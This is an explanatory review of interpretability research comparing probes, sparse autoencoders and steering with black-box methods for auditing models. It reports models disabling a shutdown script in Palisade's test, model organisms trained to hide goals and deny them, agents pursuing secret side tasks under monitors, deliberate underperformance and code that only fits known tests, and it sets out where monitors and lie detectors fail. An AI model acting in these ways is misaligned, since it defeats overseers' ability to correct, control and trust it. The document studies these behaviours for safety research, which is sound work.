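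The researchers ran the main experiments on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they took the 16 or 128 sparse autoencoder features whose average strength differed most between the two classes and fitted a linear probe to them. They compared this with five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including an ordinary linear probe and a small neural network. Reporting each approach's best test score would have favoured whichever had more versions to choose from, so they imagined a practitioner who has a "quiver" of methods and, for each task, picks the one with the highest AUC on validation data. By this standard, sparse autoencoders are useful if adding them to the quiver raises the AUC on separate test data.

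Adding sparse autoencoder probes to the practitioner's options did not raise the average AUC. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would pick one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average would fall slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the labels. The average did not improve meaningfully in any of these conditions. On eight tasks where the test examples differed from the training examples, the autoencoder features often generalised worse than an ordinary probe. One feature for "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 after translation into French, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

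Kantamneni and colleagues investigated why an earlier Anthropic experiment had found a slight advantage for sparse autoencoders. Their own probes read only the last token, and those using sparse autoencoder features beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks. Anthropic had used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. Doing the same raised the share to 19.6%, but the baseline still read only the last token. When the baseline could also use the whole text, by learning which tokens to give weight to, the share fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers write that promising results repeatedly disappeared when they searched hard for a better baseline, even though they had wanted sparse autoencoders to win.

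In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on a task closer to safety, detecting users who ask a chat model for help with something harmful. The team wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They also put harmful-looking text inside innocent instructions, such as a request to count the words in the text. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and ran the main test on 3,850 examples from other sources, with jailbreaks and innocent instructions that were not in the training data.

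An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and over 0.99 on the unfamiliar test. No single sparse autoencoder feature could fit even the training data. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar examples, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the sparse autoencoder further on chat data closed about half of the gap. The team also fitted linear probes to the sparse autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations. Without the extra chat training, these probes scored 0.002 lower than probes on the original activations for familiar test data and 0.048 lower for unfamiliar data, so the reconstructions had lost some of the relevant information.

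Smith and colleagues then stopped giving priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders and turned to other projects, including model organisms of deception and models that reason in writing. This experiment alone would not have led them to do so, but other groups had also reported failures when using sparse autoencoders to steer models or remove knowledge from them, and most of the successes involved unusual or contrived tasks. The team argued that if sparse autoencoders were a great advance, it should be easier to find tasks where they outperform other methods. It still recommends keeping them available for investigating puzzling behaviour.

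Marks objected that the experiment did not really test sparse autoencoders. Even one that found every concept in a model might not produce better classifiers, because "harmful intent" may not reduce to a few concepts. Smith and colleagues had raised the same possibility. Neel Nanda, also of the DeepMind team, replied that sparse autoencoders should help with things people care about, and that he would have accepted slightly worse results, but not such a clear gap. Both positions seem right, because the experiment is strong evidence against using the features to build this kind of detector but weak evidence about whether they are real.

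The best method in both studies was a probe, which is itself a very simple intermediate-layer analysis. Marks doesn't count probing as interpretability, because people can use a probe as a classifier without understanding its direction. The results are therefore evidence against learning a dictionary of features for such tasks, but not against reading activations.

### The defence from discovery

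Every task so far starts from a known concept. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that this explains the negative results, and that the recent successes come from discovering unknown concepts. If a concept is known, researchers can collect examples of it and train a probe directly. Sparse autoencoders should be more useful when researchers are looking for concepts they haven't yet identified, such as an unsuspected bias in a model or a pattern in medical notes that predicts patients' health.

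In the DeepMind experiment, for example, Smith and colleagues noticed while preparing their data that one of the sparse autoencoder's features that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. They corrected the data before the main comparison, and the correction also helped the linear probe, which then performed best. The published gap between the two methods may therefore understate what the sparse autoencoder contributed.

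Kantamneni and colleagues made two similar discoveries. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, a feature for full stops separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended in one. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a feature repeatedly conflicted with the labels, which often turned out to be wrong. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. In both cases an ordinary probe led to the same discovery. For example, when they ran the probe for AI-written text on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation.

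But they found these flaws with sparse autoencoders first, and it is easier to find something again when you know what to look for. A fairer comparison would give datasets with unknown flaws to two teams, one with a sparse autoencoder and one with only ordinary probes. On sentences the dataset had mislabelled, the feature was still considerably more accurate than an ordinary probe trained on the faulty labels. The case for using sparse autoencoders for discovery is plausible but much less tested than the case against using them as classifiers. In the discussion with Marks, Senthooran Rajamanoharan of the DeepMind team compared them to clustering algorithms, which also suggest hypotheses without revealing a model's true concepts. Rajamanoharan thought it unclear whether sparse autoencoders suggest better hypotheses than methods that need fewer resources.

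### When the measure replaces the goal

Both of these tests later became benchmarks. *SAEBench* (2025) automates SHIFT and scores a sparse autoencoder by

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}},$$

where $A_{\text{base}}$ is the accuracy of the biased classifier, $A_{\text{abl}}$ its accuracy after switching off the chosen features, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. With the figures from the original experiment, SHIFT without further training would score $(88.5 - 61.9)/(93.0 - 61.9) \approx 0.86$. Hua's word deletion would score slightly over 1. The benchmark includes no such competitor, because its purpose is to compare sparse autoencoders with each other. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes this score, which uses two datasets, alongside another based on the 113 probing tasks.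 A developer could raise either score for years without learning whether anyone should use a sparse autoencoder for the task.

Google DeepMind's team calls its practical tasks proxy tasks as a reminder that they are not the goal. The team advises checking, before adopting one, whether success on it would change your mind about how close the goal is. Sparse autoencoders' accuracy in reconstructing activations fails this check. The team spent much of 2024 improving it and later judged that this had taught them little about whether the features were useful. Korznikov and colleagues have since shown how misleading it can be. On artificial data with known features, three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features while accounting for about 71% of the variance.

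A better proxy for discovering a model's hidden aims is to train an aim into a model and have researchers who don't know what it is try to find it. This still differs from the real problem. In one such exercise, the researchers had access to the training documents, and searching them for suspicious content worked well. A hidden aim that arose by accident might have no such documents behind it.

The general objection to proxies is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), adds that people tend to recognise only a rising score as progress, so they drop research that explains a model without improving the score. DeepMind replies that researchers should keep looking for ways the proxy could diverge from the goal, test on different data, and change the proxy when it stops tracking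 the goal. A proxy can also be a test of understanding, such as predicting what a model will do.

The team's own warning about a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions is a good test of this reply. Suppose a share $q$ of the lies in a benchmark come with an admission in the model's written reasoning, such as "I should lie now", and the rest are silent. A detector that catches a fraction $c_a$ of the admitted lies and $c_s$ of the silent ones catches $q c_a + (1-q) c_s$ overall. Here are two imaginary detectors, with $q = 0.9$ in the benchmark and $q = 0.1$ in real use:

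| Detector | Admitted lies | Silent lies | Benchmark | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 5% | 89% | 14% |
| B | 70% | 60% | 69% | 61% |

A scores higher on the benchmark, although B would catch over four times as many lies in real use. Optimising for the benchmark score makes this worse, because with $q = 0.9$ an improvement in detecting admitted lies raises the score nine times as much as an equal improvement in detecting silent ones.

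Following DeepMind's advice would quickly show that detector A relies on admissions in the reasoning. If those are deleted and the detector is run again, its score should drop to around 5%. Searching the reasoning for phrases like "I should lie" would also catch nearly 90% of the lies in the benchmark, which shows that the task is too easy, as deleting pronouns did for SHIFT.

This check works because someone already realised that a detector could use admissions as a shortcut. To test for other shortcuts, researchers need statements they know to be lies but that the model doesn't admit are lies. They can train or instruct a model to produce these, but it may leave other traces that a detector can exploit, and the new benchmark would then have the same fault, less obviously. In *principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, Marks notes that asking the model directly would have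 been a very strong baseline in every study of true and false statements he knows of, so even the existing tests may be too easy. Nobody has any examples of strategic deception by future models to check a detector against.

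## Does it beat methods that never look inside the model?

Investigators can ask a model what it is doing without access to its activations, and they will often get an answer. The fifth standard therefore compares an analysis with the best black-box method that starts from the same materials. In two large studies from 2026, investigators who only wrote prompts and read the replies did at least as well as those who also had most of the white-box tools. Gradient methods, which calculate which inputs drive a decision, were a partial exception. White-box access has so far helped most in detecting lies that investigators cannot identify from a transcript.

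### What a question would have revealed

Zhong and colleagues warn about an elicitation confounder, where a tool seems to expose a secret that prompting the model would also have revealed. Suppose a bank screens loan applications with a language model that secretly rejects anyone who rents their home. One auditor studies ten decisions and can't find the rule. A second auditor finds it using the same ten decisions and a tool that ranks the parts of an application by their influence. Neither auditor tried writing "No, because" and letting the model finish the sentence, which it would have done with "the applicant rents".

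They prove a limit on what a tool can add once somebody has asked. Let $D$ be the decisions the auditor has seen, $V$ the explanation the model gives when asked, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new application and $Y$ the model's decision on it. Call $A_{\text{ask}}$ the highest accuracy that any predictor could reach from $D$, $V$ and $X$, and $A_{\text{tool}}$ the highest it could reach with $W$ as well. The second can't be lower than the first, and the difference between them has a limit:

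$$A_{\text{tool}} - A_{\text{ask}} \le \sqrt{\frac{I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}{2}}.$$

The term $I$ is conditional mutual information. It measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the decision for someone who already has the examples, the explanation and the new application. If the explanation states the whole rule, $I$ is zero and the tool can't improve on the best prediction made without it. In the bank example, the tool looked valuable only because $V$ was missing from the comparison.

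The bound allows a gain of 5 percentage points once $I$ reaches $2 \times 0.05^2 = 0.005$ nats, less than 1% of the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. It also applies to ideal predictors, whereas a real auditor who overlooks something in the transcript can benefit from a tool that points to it. The bound is therefore more useful for designing a comparison than for ruling out a tool. In that comparison, both auditors need the same examples and the same chance to ask questions.

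### Rules that a model may or may not explain

Zhong and colleagues built their benchmark, Pando, around this requirement. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small model, to make yes-or-no decisions about buying a car, choosing a film or breaking a safety policy. Each input has ten named fields, such as a risk estimate and whether logging is on. Each model learned its own rule, a decision tree that uses one to four of the fields.

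A third of the models learned only to answer yes or no. Another third learned to add the true reason, and the rest learned to add a false one. A model in the last group might base its answer on whether logging is off but say it was based on whether tools are available.

Each investigator is a pair of language models. GPT-5.1 receives ten inputs with the target's decisions and writes a rule, which GPT-4.1 applies to 90 new inputs. Some investigators get nothing else. Others also get either the target's continuation after "yes, because" or "no, because" (prefilling) or the output of one white-box tool on the same ten inputs. Gradient attribution estimates how strongly a small change to each field's input vectors would shift the difference between the target's scores for "yes" and "no", and relevance patching is a refinement of it. Circuit tracing is meant to map which internal features influence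 which others on the way to the answer. The table shows accuracy on the new inputs, with a margin of error of about 2 points.

| Added to the ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Prefilled explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
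| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked best. When they gave false reasons, asking was slightly harmful on balance, and relevance patching added 3.7 points over using the examples alone. The logit lens, the sparse autoencoder and circuit tracing never added more than half a point.

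Relevance patching identified the right fields better than these accuracies suggest. On a score that penalises both missed and wrongly named fields, it scored 78, against 62 for the examples alone, when the models gave no explanation. For rules with four fields, it led by 23 points, but accuracy rose by less than 4 because the investigator also has to work out thresholds, such as the risk estimate at which the decision changes. With three examples instead of ten, relevance patching led in accuracy by about 10 points in the conditions without a true explanation.

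An ordinary black-box program makes even this success less clear. It searches for decision trees consistent with the ten examples and takes a vote among them. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions, beating gradient attribution in two of them and almost matching relevance patching when explanations were false. The program was built on the correct assumption that the rule was a tree, which an auditor of a real model wouldn't know. Still, GPT-5.1 evidently missed some of the information in the examples, so part of the gain from relevance patching may have made up for a weak reading of the transcript.

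### Why most of the tools failed

Zhong and colleagues then examined the tools' scores without an investigator, in 80 of the car-buying models. Each tool in effect gives every field a score for importance. They calculated how much of the variation in these scores came from which field it was, how much from the field's value, and how much from whether the model's rule used the field, which is the only one of the three that helps anyone find the rule.

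| Tool | Which field | Its value | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradient attribution | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder, by feature strength | 10.2% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder, by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The logit lens may show "colour" prominently because the prompt mentions the car's colour, whether or not the model's decision depends on it. Gradients come closer to a causal test, since they estimate how the decision would change if the input changed.

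Gradient attribution is a white-box method, but it measures how much each input field influences the output and does not describe any intermediate layer. Pando is therefore evidence that access to a model's internals can help, although reading its layers with current tools did not. Zhong and colleagues gave a coding agent about 25 hours to find a better method. After 78 experiments, it had gained another 1 to 2 points, mostly by combining and presenting the existing signals better.

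The setting is artificial, with labelled fields and a very small model, and investigators couldn't choose their own questions. The researchers consider this a favourable case for the tools, so they treat the results as a warning about harder cases. That seems right for methods meant to find the basis of a decision. The warning is less clearly justified for methods meant to detect an unexpected topic in the activations, because in Pando every relevant topic is already in the prompt.

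### Audits of models that don't confess

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave investigators more freedom and a less clear-cut target. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another is giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. The team then trained every model not to confess. The milder version of this training had models imitate answers that reveal nothing, and the stronger version also penalised confessions.

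The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could talk freely with the target and then make ten guesses at the behaviour. It guessed correctly in 35.5% of runs. Extra black-box tools did not help at first. Success was between 34.5% and 35.0% when the investigator could also prefill the target's answers, have the target write the user's next message, or have it continue plain text outside the chat format. Sheshadri and colleagues then added a helper model that wrote many varied prompts for each tool and returned all the results. Success rose to 51.6% for prefilling, 53.2% for user messages and 58.0% for plain text.

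The white-box tools were activation oracles, a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and two kinds of steering vector. Their value depended on how the target had been trained. With the milder training against confession, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% for targets trained on documents, but left it at about 34% for targets trained on conversations. With the stronger training, they lowered success by 3.5 points for documents and 3.8 for conversations. Steering the target towards honesty reduced success to 22.3% overall.

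Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that black-box tools work best, but their result partly reflects how each tool was used. The black-box techniques didn't help until the helper model operated them. The researchers ran the sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracle on a fixed set of 50 general prompts, although they filtered the output. These tools might also improve if a helper model aimed them at suspicious topics.

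The difficulty of turning evidence into a correct guess is a result in its own right, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They trace it to three causes:

- Investigators neglected useful tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation without the helper, they never used it.
- Noisy tools distracted them. Targets steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.
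- They failed to draw the conclusion. One target cheated on programming problems by writing code that fitted only the known test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator went on asking general questions about puzzles and code.

White-box tools did sometimes supply the missing idea. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder, 14 with the activation oracle, and 15 using plain text with the helper. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, is a small model by late 2026 standards, and a better one might make better use of such clues. CHIVE is a reason for caution, because activation readers gave no uplift to much stronger models there.

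### Lies that the transcript can't expose

Audits by people give some support to the case for more access. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 auditing game in which Marks and others trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. Three succeeded, but the training documents were also available to search, so the game doesn't isolate what interpretability contributed. In another game that year, Taylor and others trained models to underperform deliberately on tests, and black-box access was not enough to identify them.

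The clearest results in favour of reading activations come from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that the model should know to be false. In most cases the evidence of the lie is in the transcript itself. For example, an assistant gives a wrong answer and then says "Yes" when the user asks whether it answered accurately. The most flexible probe was a small transformer that combined information from six layers and many tokens.

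The researchers tested the probes on AI agents that worked on an ordinary task while secretly pursuing another. After each step, they inserted the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They wrote the agent's reply themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No", and compared the probe's scores for the two. On the SHADE-Arena tests, this method reached an AUC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best language model monitor that read the agent's actions. This means the probe ranked a harmful step below a harmless one in 1.3% of pairs, and the monitor did so in 2.3%. On BashArena, with a more specific question, the AUCs were 0.980 and 0.976.

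The text monitors had no access to the agent's reasoning. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that monitors with this access are the most powerful black-box kind, but they leave them out because they expect reasoning to become a less reliable guide in future models. Under Marks's fair-fight rule, the value of the probes' advantage over the text monitors depends on whether reasoning does become less reliable. Anyone who can read an agent's reasoning today can use a stronger black-box monitor than the ones the probes beat.

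In a second experiment, two model organisms both deny having a particular hidden goal. One is lying and the other is telling the truth, but their transcripts have the same form, so someone who only reads them must guess. The probe distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies with 3% false alarms. It was trained mainly on lies that a reader could check, which makes it less likely that it merely learned to recognise one of these models. Earlier probes had failed in the same setting. So a probe may fail because its training data is too narrow or its design too simple, even if the activations contain the information.

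*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) gives the general principle that a monitor that reads activations can outperform one that reads the transcript only on claims the transcript doesn't settle. This assumes that neither monitor makes mistakes. Real monitors do, which is presumably how the probes gained their small lead on SHADE-Arena even though the harmful actions were visible in the transcript.

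Even a method that could beat these alternatives may not do so. Denamganaï tested whether descriptions from a natural-language autoencoder matched the right activation. They beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but they beat copies of themselves with a single claim made false only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 points), which is hard to distinguish from guessing. Training never rewards a description for excluding a false alternative. The experiment covered 35 cases and tested only claims about what the conversation said, which should be the easiest to get right.

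Other direct comparisons are mixed. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite several in which probes matched or beat black-box monitors, including work by Parrack and others (2025) that covers many tasks, but they cite AuditBench as evidence in favour of black-box methods. One difference is that a black-box monitor reads a finished transcript, while an auditor can keep asking the model questions. Questioning both models might reveal a difference between the two denials that nobody could find by reading them.

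### Steering against prompting

For changing behaviour, the black-box alternative is to tell the model what to do. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared the two on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Each method had to make a Gemma-2 model work the concept into its answers to unrelated instructions. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

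$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

which is zero if any of the three is zero. An answer that praises the bridge in perfect English but ignores the instruction therefore earns nothing. For steering methods, the researchers chose the best strength for each concept on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half. They also measured how well each method detects a concept in a text.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
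|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | not applicable | 0.914 |

LoRA is a form of further training that takes little compute, and ReFT-r1 is the researchers' own method, which learns one direction for both detecting and steering. Prompting was clearly the best way to steer, and its score rose from about 0.7 on the model with 2 billion parameters to 1.07 on the one with 9 billion. The steering methods showed no such improvement. In detection, simple methods that read activations were slightly ahead of prompting, but their scores were so close to those from counting words that the task can't have required much understanding. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection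 but nearly the worst for steering, so a direction that reveals a concept doesn't necessarily control it.

Later papers disputed the low score for sparse autoencoders. *AxBench* had used automatic labels to choose which feature to steer with, and many features respond to a concept without doing much to produce it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) kept only features that strongly affect the output and nearly tripled the score. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled features using the topic tags that people attach to posts on the question-and-answer sites of Stack Exchange. With the new labels, steering came close to LoRA but not to prompting. They remark that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, since developers train chat models to follow instructions. But for someone deciding which method to use, that training is a good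 reason to choose prompting.

The original finding that prompting beats every form of steering no longer holds for part of the benchmark. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) beat prompting at layer 20 of both Gemma models by training its interventions to imitate the changes that a prompt causes in the activations. On the smaller model, the answers also became noticeably less relevant to the instruction. In a separate test, adding steering to a prompt made models follow instructions more accurately than the prompt alone did, though some models became somewhat less coherent.

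### Whether planted flaws are a fair test

Pando, AuditBench and the experiment with two denials all rely on model organisms, and the way researchers plant a flaw can favour one kind of tool. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training alters a small, readable part of a model's activations, which may make a planted flaw easier to find there than a natural one. Their best black-box tool, which has the target continue plain text, probably had a similar advantage on document-trained models, because they had learned their behaviour from plain text. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on those with the milder training against confession. On conversation-trained models with the stronger training, no tool beat ordinary chatting by more than 2.1 points.

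Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, looked for the opposite problem, in which tools fail because training has badly damaged the model. They compared the original Gemma with 80 of the Pando models that had learned to give no explanation. The Pando models' chat quality had fallen to 86% of the original's, and their score for how natural their written reasoning looked had fallen to 47%. Some wrote nothing when asked for a reason. This seems to be a side effect of training a model to output a single word, though an auditor might mistake it for concealment.

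They then retrained the 80 models on the same rules with DPO, a method that teaches a model to prefer one answer to another. This restored much of the lost quality. The logit lens generally became more useful on the models that recovered most, and changes in the quality measures accounted for about a quarter of the variation in its improvement. In a separate collection of 19 small model organisms, the logit lens was more informative on models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Damage to the models may therefore partly explain Pando's negative result for the logit lens.

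No simple correction follows. Wang and colleagues also trained 163 versions of a Llama model to have biased medical judgement, such as tending to recommend lower doses for Asian patients. Among models with this bias, the Jacobian lens revealed more in those that had kept more medical knowledge, but among models with a gender bias, it revealed less in those that had kept better chat quality. All three white-box tools helped an auditor find the racial bias, but honesty steering made a bias about age harder to find. Black-box audits succeeded mainly on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). This is the elicitation confounder again, in a more realistic setting.

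These links are correlations, and retraining changes many things at once, but they still show that a ranking of tools from one set of model organisms may not hold for another, let alone for flaws that nobody planted. Testing on planted flaws is a reasonable way to find out whether a tool can work at all, but it gives a poor estimate of the tool's advantage over prompting in a real audit.

### A case of shutdown resistance

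In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, reported that some models sabotage an attempt to shut them down. In its test, a model solves maths problems on a computer and requests each one with a command. Partway through, a message warns that the next request will shut the machine down, before the model can submit its answers. Some models disabled the shutdown script. The reason was unclear, but one possible explanation was a drive to survive.

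Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes how its interpretability team investigated apparent resistance to shutdown without using interpretability. The team reproduced the situation with Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted the model as compliant only if it made the next request immediately. It complied in 7% of 1,000 episodes. When the opening message said that a shutdown might come and that the model must allow it, compliance rose to 84%. The team then read Gemini's reasoning in the remaining episodes, and each time Gemini had written that it needed to finish its task or save its work.

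That suggested a conflict between two instructions, so the team rewrote the message to say that allowing shutdown took priority over everything else. They also told Gemini to keep making requests, because in some episodes the model had stopped acting, believing this was how to accept a shutdown. Compliance rose to 100% and stayed there when the team added that the model would be wiped and replaced, and when the shutdown came after Gemini had submitted its answers. The same prompts had the same effect on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

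Palisade's own clarified prompts had reduced resistance without eliminating it, and when Google DeepMind tried them, they worked less well than the team's own. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which reports over 100,000 trials on thirteen models, also found that resistance depends on wording and on whether the instruction comes from the user or the system prompt. So the rewritten message may not prevent resistance in other settings, but it was enough to show that this experiment provides little evidence of a survival drive.

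A critic in the discussion of the post accepted the data but objected to the word "ambiguity". The critic argued that Gemini recognised that avoiding shutdown would help it finish the task, which is the reasoning that worries safety researchers, and that an explicit order only outweighed this reasoning. One of the investigators replied that an interest in finishing this particular task explains everything they saw. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, because both predict that a clear order will work.

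The method depended on Gemini writing down its reasons, and on those reasons being the real ones. Rewriting the prompt tested the explanation without relying on what Gemini had written, but it could not show whether Gemini believed the shutdown was real. In 89% of the episodes where Gemini was warned and still did not comply, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

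## What does an analysis cost, and how should the cost be counted?

Running a linear probe adds almost no computation when the model is already processing the text, because the probe uses activations the model computes anyway. Most of the cost comes earlier, from collecting examples, training the probe and finding out where it fails. A monitor that reads text usually needs less preparation but more computation per conversation, so which is cheaper depends largely on how often someone will use the analysis before the model changes.

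### One-off costs and costs per use

| Cost | Who usually bears it | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | Outside auditors (developers already have it) | Once per model |
| Storing activations | The research team | During development |
| Training a dictionary or activation reader | Whoever builds it | Once per model |
| Labelled examples | The research team | Once, with additions when usage changes |
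| Researcher time | The research team | During development, and at every use if a person must interpret the output |
| Computing and delay | The company and its users | At every use |
| Retraining | Whoever maintains the tool | With each new model |
| Misplaced confidence | Anyone who relies on a wrong result | When the analysis fails unnoticed |

If the preparation costs $F$ and each use costs $c$, the average cost over $n$ uses is

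$$\frac{F}{n} + c.$$

Suppose a probe costs 20,000 dollars to develop and almost nothing to run, while a ready-made language model monitor costs a tenth of a cent per conversation. An outside auditor with 5,000 conversations would pay 5 dollars for the monitor or 20,000 dollars for the probe, which is 4 dollars per conversation. A company with 100 million conversations would pay 100,000 dollars for the monitor or 20,000 dollars for the probe. The two cost the same at 20 million conversations.

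If the company replaces its model every 10 million conversations and has to build the probe from scratch each time, the probe never recovers its cost. But the team can reuse the labelled conversations, because they are text and can be run through the new model to get new activations. If that reduces the cost of each later probe to 5,000 dollars, the probe breaks even with the third model.

### Why a probe is cheap to run

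A linear probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each number in an activation. In Llama-3.3-70B an activation has 8,192 numbers, which makes about 16,000 operations per token. A language model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it reads, which makes 16 billion for a monitor with 8 billion parameters. The ratio is

$$\frac{2 \times 8{,}000{,}000{,}000}{2 \times 8{,}192} \approx 977{,}000.$$

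*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of calculation to estimate that probes save six orders of magnitude of compute. It counts the compute for use but not for training, and it assumes that Llama-3.3-70B is already answering the user, so obtaining its activations takes no extra compute. An auditor who has only saved transcripts would have to run the 70-billion-parameter model again, at 140 billion operations per token. The probe would then take nearly nine times as much compute as the 8-billion-parameter monitor.

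The ratio is also a poor guide to the total bill. By the same count, the small monitor adds about 11% to the cost of running the 70-billion-parameter model, so replacing the monitor with a probe saves only about that much, however large the ratio. The saving is much bigger if the monitor has to be as capable as the model it watches. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that monitoring must be cheap because making Gemini twice as expensive to run would double the budget Google needs for it.

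Even more elaborate probes take little compute. One that reads all 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B, each with 5,376 numbers, needs about 667,000 operations per token, roughly 1/12,000 of what a monitor with 4 billion parameters needs. Probes also add little delay, since they can update a running score as each token arrives. A separate monitor has to process the conversation itself, and users have to wait for it if the company holds back the answer until the check is done.

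### Two stages

A company can also use a probe to decide which conversations a more expensive classifier should read. Suppose the probe passes on 2% of all traffic, including 95% of the bad cases, and the classifier recognises 90% of the bad cases it sees. If the two make their mistakes independently, together they catch

$$0.95 \times 0.90 = 85.5\%$$

of the bad cases, for about 2% of what it would cost to run the classifier on everything. This assumes that the forwarded conversations are of average length. If they are three times as long, the cost is closer to 6%.

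Independence between the probe and the classifier has a limited effect on the catch rate. Both have to flag a case for the pair to catch it, so the rate is lowest, at 85%, when each catches everything the other misses. It is highest, at 90%, when the probe catches every case that the classifier does.

The number of false alarms depends heavily on whether the probe and the classifier wrongly flag the same conversations. Suppose that 100 of a million conversations are bad and that the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On its own, the classifier would raise about 10,000 false alarms. Now suppose the probe forwards only 20,000 conversations to it, almost all of them harmless. If the two make errors independently, the classifier would wrongly flag only about 200 of these. But a student's question about a famous hack may well trigger both. If every harmless conversation that triggers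 the classifier also triggers the probe, the pair raises all 10,000 false alarms. A team therefore needs to measure the classifier's error rate on the conversations that the probe forwards rather than on ordinary traffic.

The calculation also treats the probe's 95% as fixed, although it is an average over one particular mix of cases. If users start sending inputs on which the probe catches only 1% of bad cases, the pair can't catch more than 1% of them, however good the classifier is.

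Some designs avoid this ceiling on the catch rate by combining the two scores, or by using the probe alone for clear cases in both directions and forwarding only the uncertain ones to the monitor. McKenzie and colleagues forwarded the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median and averaged the two scores. This often worked better than either method alone, even when the monitor was weaker than the probe, which suggests that the two make different mistakes. With their strongest monitor, the combination was almost as accurate as the monitor alone and took much less computing.

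### A test on high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations in which a model's answer could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes on conversations that GPT-4o had generated and labelled, and tested them on six datasets from other sources, including medical notes and dialogues about mental health. The best probes had an average AUC above 0.91, comparable to that of language model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters.

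The result is less impressive when false alarms have to be rare. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model monitor caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. A single word could also mislead the probe, which flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit, but not after the researchers deleted "emergency".

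The probe improved considerably with as few as 32 labelled examples from the conditions in which it would be used, and with enough of them it outperformed Llama-3.3-70B prompted to do the same job. This is good evidence that a few labelled examples can help a lot, but weaker evidence that probes are better than language model monitors, because the researchers did not give the trained monitors the same examples.

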